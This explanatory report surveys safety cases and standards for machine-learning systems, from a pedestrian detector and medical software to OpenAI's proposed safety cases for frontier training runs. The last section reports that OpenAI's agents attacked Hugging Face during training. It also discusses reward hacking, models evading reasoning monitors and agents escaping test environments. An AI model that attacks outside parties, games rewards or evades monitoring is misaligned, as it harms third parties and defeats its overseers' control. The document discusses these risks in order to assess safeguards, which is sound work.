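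The same choice limits what the verification can show. The verification data contain 1,848 scenarios with people but only three figures, each appearing in 616 scenarios: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. If the detector did worse on the woman, nobody could tell whether the cause was her sex or her clothes. The specification also covers only upright people, so testing against the requirements would not count it as a failure if the detector missed someone sitting or lying on the road.

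Generating labels in a simulator removes human slips but not systematic errors. In one test image, the detector draws a box around the visible part of a pedestrian and scores an IoU of only 0.3, which counts as a false detection. Borg and colleagues suspect that a single visible pixel lower on the person's body made the automatic label much taller. The label follows the rule exactly, so the same error will recur whenever a stray pixel is visible. Because braking would have been correct, they conclude that tests on single images cannot replace tests of the whole system.

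For those tests, Borg and colleagues divided the possible situations with pedestrians into 2,430 combinations and chose 25 that cover every pair of values. They added 13 scenarios with objects such as cubes and cones, and repeated all 38 with small random changes. Covering pairs requires far fewer tests than covering every combination, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present, such as when the pedestrian is a child, is far away and is walking diagonally. Borg and colleagues report that system testing supported their requirement of 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres, and they consider the evidence for the learned component sufficient.

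A second learned model, called a safety cage, rejects images that differ too much from the training data, to prevent ghost braking. It operates only on objects at least 10 metres away, because its results for closer ones were highly unreliable. Once it has rejected an object, the object stays rejected whatever later frames show. This rule is questionable in a system that has to save lives, because the chance of ten misses in a row is tiny only if each new frame offers another chance to detect the person, and a single wrong rejection removes all the later chances. The problem resembles the side effects of design in the Boeing 777's sensor unit, because each part of the design is sensible on its own.

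Borg and colleagues draw three lessons for others:

- Synthetic data are weakest in their negative examples, the images without a pedestrian.
- The scoring of object detectors is so unintuitive that the project team itself needs training in it.
- The formula that ranks candidate models contains decisions about trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it.

The figures support the first lesson. The team chose its confidence threshold to keep false detections at 0.1 per cent on 27,843 validation images. Only about 2 per cent of the development images lack a pedestrian, and 0.23 per cent show a cylinder, the only other object in them. If the validation images have the same proportions, about 64 of them show a cylinder, which is very little evidence about the animals and traffic cones that a real car would meet.

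### The wildfire alert system and other uses of AMLAS

Hawkins, who also helped to create AMLAS, led a team that applied the whole method to a learned system for wildfire alerts. According to a short summary by Paterson and colleagues, the team based its argument on two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one, and explained how each AMLAS stage controls them. The stop-sign and SMIRK cases have the same pair of hazards. Starting from hazards helps a reviewer judge which data errors matter. For example, a labelling rule that leaves out small fires contributes to the first hazard, and one that counts factory smoke as fire contributes to the second. The summary does not describe the data, the errors the team looked for, or what the team found hard.

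They are more informative about the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The difficult part was defining the scope and the safety requirements, because both the illness and the hospital setting are complex and uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what an unsafe treatment would be and how the system's recommendations could lead to one. Paterson and colleagues still consider it an open question how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, and their own mAP threshold illustrates why.

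### Safety cases for newer kinds of AI

Two publications from 2026 extend safety cases to systems built on large general-purpose models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates based on a review of 112 earlier studies. It applies one template to a government pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaces one of the two people who score each bid for a public contract.

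Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between the two reviewers averaged 2.8 per cent with the AI and 3.0 per cent with two humans. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. On 200 bids, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid. A process could also meet the acceptance limit of 5 per cent inconsistency while being two-thirds more inconsistent than the human one. The average, like the pooled frame rate, can hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose the AI always marks down first-time bidders, who submit 2.8 per cent of the bids, and agrees with the human on all the others. The inconsistency would still be 2.8 per cent, and the system would pass. Nor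 does agreement show that the scores are correct, since two reviewers who follow the same faulty scoring guide would agree perfectly.

The case hardly deals with development errors. Lee and colleagues treat test results as inputs to the argument and leave the processes that produce them to other work. The closest they come is the root-cause argument, in which the team observes a failure, tests competing explanations and shows that a correction removes the cause. This suits errors that have already caused a failure, but it does not prompt anyone to look for the rest. They sensibly chose not to train the system on past evaluations, because it would then have agreed with the human reviewers partly by imitating them.

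They find it hard to keep a safety case valid while the system changes. A supplier may update a model without the user's control or knowledge, and each update can undermine the earlier evidence. They also point out that evaluation methods lack standards, so outsiders struggle to reproduce the results.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, consider cars that take instructions in ordinary language. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a sentence such as "overtake the lorry" into driving actions. The new danger is that the car obeys an unsafe instruction, for instance by reversing towards a pedestrian. Yu and colleagues propose one argument pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones, with separate claims for situations such as junctions, lane changes and U-turns. They apply both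 patterns to SimLingo, a VLA system that drives in a simulator.

Yu and colleagues' argument is about what the car does with instructions, and it contains little about how errors in the data or training could make the car do the wrong thing. They do notice a likely source of such errors. Whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation, so somebody has to label instructions as safe or dangerous in context. For example, "Reverse" is harmless in an empty car park. If annotators label that instruction without seeing the scene, the model may learn to obey it everywhere, and testing with labels from the same annotators would not reveal the mistake.

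Their procedure for building the safety case also has a weak step. For each claim at the bottom of the argument, the engineer searches the system's documents for suitable evidence. Leveson criticises this habit of searching for support.

### Who checked these arguments

SMIRK had the most independent scrutiny. The company Semcon and the research institute RISE developed the model. Engineers from Infotiv, a Swedish company in the project, led the verification and took no part in developing the model. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, first alone and then together. They compared their separate findings to estimate how much work remained, using a form of the overlap calculation for two lists of errors. The inspection of the requirements added two that had been missing, on the size and the appearance of pedestrians.

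These reviewers all came from organisations whose staff wrote the paper, so they were independent of the developers but not of the project. For the finished safety case, Borg and colleagues relied on workshops and the journal's peer review. They describe their work as the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators, which makes it better evidence for the method than the wildfire case.

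The two publications from 2026 report no independent check of their example arguments. Lee and colleagues list expert reviews among their evidence and propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders validate safety cases in future. Yu and colleagues derived their patterns partly from SimLingo and then demonstrated them on SimLingo, so the demonstration shows only that the patterns fit that system.

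Another advantage of SMIRK is that its code, data and whole safety argument are public. Anyone with access to the simulator could add a pedestrian on crutches and rerun the tests.

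## What sector standards and regulators require

A regulator can prescribe the steps that developers must follow, or let developers choose their own and require an argument that the result is safe. Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and colleagues (2013) compared the two approaches in *Assurance cases and prescriptive software safety certification*, using the software that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes as an example. They showed how a team could build a safety case for that software, then how the team could follow prescriptive aviation guidelines instead.

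When a standard prescribes the steps, a supplier knows at the start what it will have to deliver, and an assessor can compare one project with another. But the steps don't explain why the work is enough for a particular system, such as an aircraft's brakes. For example, a guideline might call for tests that exercise every decision in the code. A complete coverage report satisfies it, but the reader still has to work out what the report shows about the risk of the brakes failing on landing. In a safety case, the team has to explain in writing how the evidence relates to that risk, and a reviewer can dispute the explanation. However, the team also chooses its own evidence, and an inexperienced team may choose badly.

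Hawkins and colleagues see a role for both approaches. Developers can follow a prescriptive standard to produce evidence, then write an argument that explains how the evidence supports safety. This is sensible, but they compared the approaches only on paper, so the comparison shows what each one makes visible, not which one leads to safer software.

Britain's nuclear industry already combines safety cases with compliance with standards. According to *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, nuclear licensees must produce safety cases, and the licence conditions set high-level goals instead of steps. Where a system's reliability depends heavily on software, the regulator's principles also call for compliance with appropriate standards and practices.

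### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 combines prescribed steps with a safety case. The steps become stricter as the Automotive Safety Integrity Level rises from A to D. This level reflects how severe a hazard is, how often people are exposed to it and how easily a driver can control it. The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions and excludes a system's nominal performance. The status of a bad labelling rule is therefore unclear, because a detector that misses kneeling people because of such a rule is behaving as it was trained to. Insufficient performance falls under ISO 21448, which requires a result, namely that the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios is acceptable.

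ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses the gap directly by including systematic errors in AI elements in its stated scope, along with random hardware errors and insufficient outputs. It extends both older standards and covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance.

According to the introduction, ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for the process or the product because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for a "project-specific assurance argument", with a chapter on building and evaluating that argument and an annex with an example structure.

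The chapter on data is the most useful for development errors. It follows a dataset through safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. A team that did the safety analysis well would ask how labels could go wrong before anyone started labelling. Other chapters cover development frameworks and tools, and retraining and renewed approval after release. Hazard analysis is outside the scope, so the pedestrian team has to get its hazards from the engineers responsible for the whole car.

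These documents are at different stages:

- **ISO 26262.** The second edition, from 2018, is still in force. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), the part on software, passed a review in 2024. A third edition is in preparation. National standards bodies began a 12-week vote on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), which covers supporting processes such as change management and software tools, on 14 October 2026.
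- **ISO 21448.** ISO published it as a full standard in 2022, replacing the earlier specification.
- **ISO/PAS 8800.** ISO published it in December 2024 and marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. A series of full standards, ISO 8800, is planned. ISO registered the first part, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on 7 October 2026. It will define terms and concepts, and a second part will set general requirements that apply whatever the AI technology.

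*Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, records work since June on a report that would apply the specification to real uses. Such examples are needed because two teams could follow the current specification and still disagree widely on how many label checks are enough.

The draft third edition exempts systems already under development when ISO publishes it. When engineers change an existing system, ISO asks them to tailor the safety work to the change, but retraining a model still means repeating every safety test.

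ISO writes the standards but does not inspect anyone's work. Under ISO 26262, the manufacturer arranges reviews, an audit and an assessment. The reviewers must be more independent at higher integrity levels, though they can still work for the same company. In Europe, approval authorities separately examine automated driving systems before manufacturers may sell them.

### Aviation

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning comes closest to the claim that development errors are acceptably managed. Its approach, learning assurance, is planned work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", and that the component meets its requirements and handles inputs outside the training data. The wording adapts a long-standing aviation definition that referred to errors in requirements, design and implementation.

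The guidance mainly sets objectives for the development process, which cover managing data, training the model, verifying it, implementing it on the aircraft's hardware and verifying it again. The applicant also has to provide results, including measured performance. The applicant has to define the conditions in which the component will operate and show that the data represent those conditions. EASA, as the certifying authority, judges whether the applicant has met the objectives.

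On some runways, the first stretch of tarmac is not meant for touchdown, and a painted line called a displaced threshold marks where the landing area starts. If the labelling guide for a camera system that finds the runway during landing told annotators to mark the near edge of the tarmac, the system would aim short at every such runway. The EASA definition covers this error, but the applicant still has to think of it, as with the kneeling pedestrians.

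EASA's guidance is not binding. In November 2025 the agency opened a three-month consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, with methods that applicants could use to show compliance. EASA intends these as a common basis for later rules in particular areas of aviation. Applicants can usually propose another method, but they must then show that it meets the same rule.

The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain machine learning. Its first version concentrates on models that stop learning before they enter service. They had not published a final version when EASA opened its consultation, so a project that intends to rely on the standard should agree with the authority on which draft or edition to use.

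### Medicine

England's health service requires a safety argument from manufacturers of health software, under the standard DCB0129, and from the hospitals and other organisations that use it, under DCB0160. Each must keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case and have a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who takes responsibility for the work. A supplement based on AMLAS explains how to argue for the safety of a learned component within that framework. It adds the stages on data, learning and verification that the general standards lack, but it is only guidance and, like AMLAS, lacks a claim about hazardous errors.

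Two safety cases are useful because the harm from a labelling rule depends on the hospital's queue, as in the head-scan example. The company has to disclose what its rule leaves out, and the hospital has to assess that omission against its own waiting times. Clinical safety officers on both sides check the work. No regulator has to approve either safety case, although medical devices must meet separate device regulations.

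The US Food and Drug Administration takes a different approach to updates. Normally, a significant change to a medical device needs a new submission. Under a law of December 2022, a manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In guidance that it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA recommends that the plan contain:

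- a description of the intended changes, specific enough to verify;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with criteria that the update must meet;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another.

If the head-scan company retrains its software every six months within an approved plan, it does not need a new submission to release a version that meets the plan's criteria. The FDA therefore checks the process and the criteria beforehand, and the company checks most of the results.

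The plan can also preserve an old mistake. If it requires every retrained version to be tested on the same test set, and older bleeds in that set are labelled "no bleed", each version can pass while missing the same patients. Correcting the labelling rule may fall outside the plan and need a new review, whereas retraining on the faulty labels would not. A company can reduce this problem by including label corrections in the plan, with specialists who have not seen the old labels grading a new test set. Even then, the device must stay within its intended use, so a product cleared only for fresh bleeding might need a new submission.

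### Industry in general

IEC 61508 is the basis for many sector standards for electronic safety systems, including ISO 26262. It sets four safety integrity levels and recommends development techniques for each, so its requirements mainly concern the development process. Assessors must be independent of the developers, and for the highest level they normally come from another organisation.

The second edition (2010) predates modern machine learning. One of its tables advises against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at levels 2 to 4, and engineers sometimes read this as a ban on learned components. The entry concerns a technique for correcting faults in a running system, so it is a poor basis for judging a pedestrian detector. The standard also has no techniques for checking labels or training, which is a more serious problem.

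ISO/IEC TR 5469, a companion report from 2024, helps engineers decide how far existing standards apply to AI. It uses two scales. The usage level reflects the task the AI performs, and the technology class reflects how complex the problem is and how well existing standards fit the technology. For Class I, those standards are sufficient. A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might qualify, but an image classifier with millions of weights would not.

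The lack of guidance on AI-based tools in ISO/PAS 8800, the car specification, also shows in the usage levels. The specification corresponds to levels A1, A2 and C, but not to level B, which covers AI used only during development. The companion report gives guidance but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. A more formal successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in draft.

### The EU AI Act

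For systems it classes as high-risk, the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Providers must manage how they collect, label and clean data, look for gaps and biases, and keep technical documentation that explains what they did.

This is closer to an artefact claim than most sector rules are, but it does not require providers to identify which data errors could cause harm. A provider could spend its whole budget correcting misspelt street names and leave the kneeling people unlabelled. The Act's separate duty to manage risks should prevent that if the same people manage the risks and correct the data.

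*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product safety law. For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves most of these duties to future sector rules.

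For many listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, but products that already need an outside assessor still need one. A substantial change requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn in service, however, changes that the provider described and the initial assessment covered do not count as substantial. This exception resembles the FDA's plan and has the same weakness.

### Which claims each rule supports

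In the table, "process" means prescribed or documented work, "result" means a property that the product or data must have, and "argument" means a reasoned case for safety.

| Rule | Main demand | Claims it supports | What the developer must still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Process and argument | Process claims for ordinary code and tools | That data and training introduced no hazardous errors |
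| ISO 21448 | Result | Remaining performance limits are acceptable | That no correctable mistake caused them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Argument | Process and artefact claims for data, model and tools | Which errors matter here, and how much evidence is enough |
| EASA's learning assurance | Process and result | Process claims from data to deployed model | That the labelling rule fits the hazard |
| NHS standards with AMLAS | Argument | Hazard claims and the AMLAS claims | That the team dealt with each listed error |
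| FDA change plans | Process and result | Claims that a planned update reopens | That old and new tests do not share a mistake |
| IEC 61508 | Process | Process claims for ordinary software | Nearly everything specific to learning |
| EU AI Act | Process and result | Data claims, and records behind process claims | Which data errors could lead to harm |

A developer can use the third column to avoid doing the same work twice. For instance, the records for the EU AI Act can also support AMLAS claim G3.3, that the data satisfy their requirements. The last column lists the work that a certificate is unlikely to cover.

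### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Developers of general-purpose models have no established equivalent of these sector standards, but OpenAI proposed one element of such a system on 28 September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on one of its most capable ("frontier") models. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI describes as an "aspirational north star". The company expects it to be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

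The proposal followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It addresses the risk that an AI agent with access to tools may cause harm during training, which hardly arises in the sectors above. Training a pedestrian detector on an office computer does not endanger anyone, so York's argument is about whether training left errors in the product. OpenAI, by contrast, first has to ask whether it is safe to let the training run continue.

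Some of the guidelines still concern development errors. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean training datasets with AI agents and human review, and avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task. Graders, the programs that score a model's behaviour, should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitoring of that reasoning. These measures would support process claims about data and reward. Other guidelines are meant to contain the model during training or preserve evidence. For example, developers should attack their own test environment to find gaps, and keep records of agent activity that nobody can alter.

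According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, developers should be able to identify everything they used a misaligned model for, including generating data and scoring other models. A record of these uses would be useful in any sector. A car company, for example, needs one if it discovers that a faulty detector labelled images for its successor.

The guidelines have a narrower scope than a sector safety case. The Indian Express reports that they cover only reinforcement learning and exclude deployment inside or outside the company. Deployment is central to safety cases as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them. It is difficult to make a safety case for a training run because the model changes during the run. Evidence that an agent could not escape its test environment may no longer hold a few days later. OpenAI's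 answer includes live monitoring and, as IT之家 reports, an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could stop the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The veto is a real power, but all these people work for the company that wants the model. In aviation, applicants also review their own work, but an independent authority makes the final decision.

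Much of the proposal consists of recommended practices, so it so far resembles a prescriptive standard more than a safety case. The practices have the advantage of being specific enough for an outsider to check. A safety case would also need to link each practice to a hazard and show why the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, it would have to list the kinds of escape that the attacks on the test environment covered, and show why a model that improved during the run could not find another.

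By 18 November, OpenAI had begun to put the idea into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to external use. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The reviews extend beyond training but remain within OpenAI and its foundation.

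The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the September guidelines would be enough, but considers them far better than current practice if OpenAI implements them fully. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. A shared standard would let reviewers compare companies, but the body would be as independent as an aviation authority only if the three companies could not overrule its assessors.
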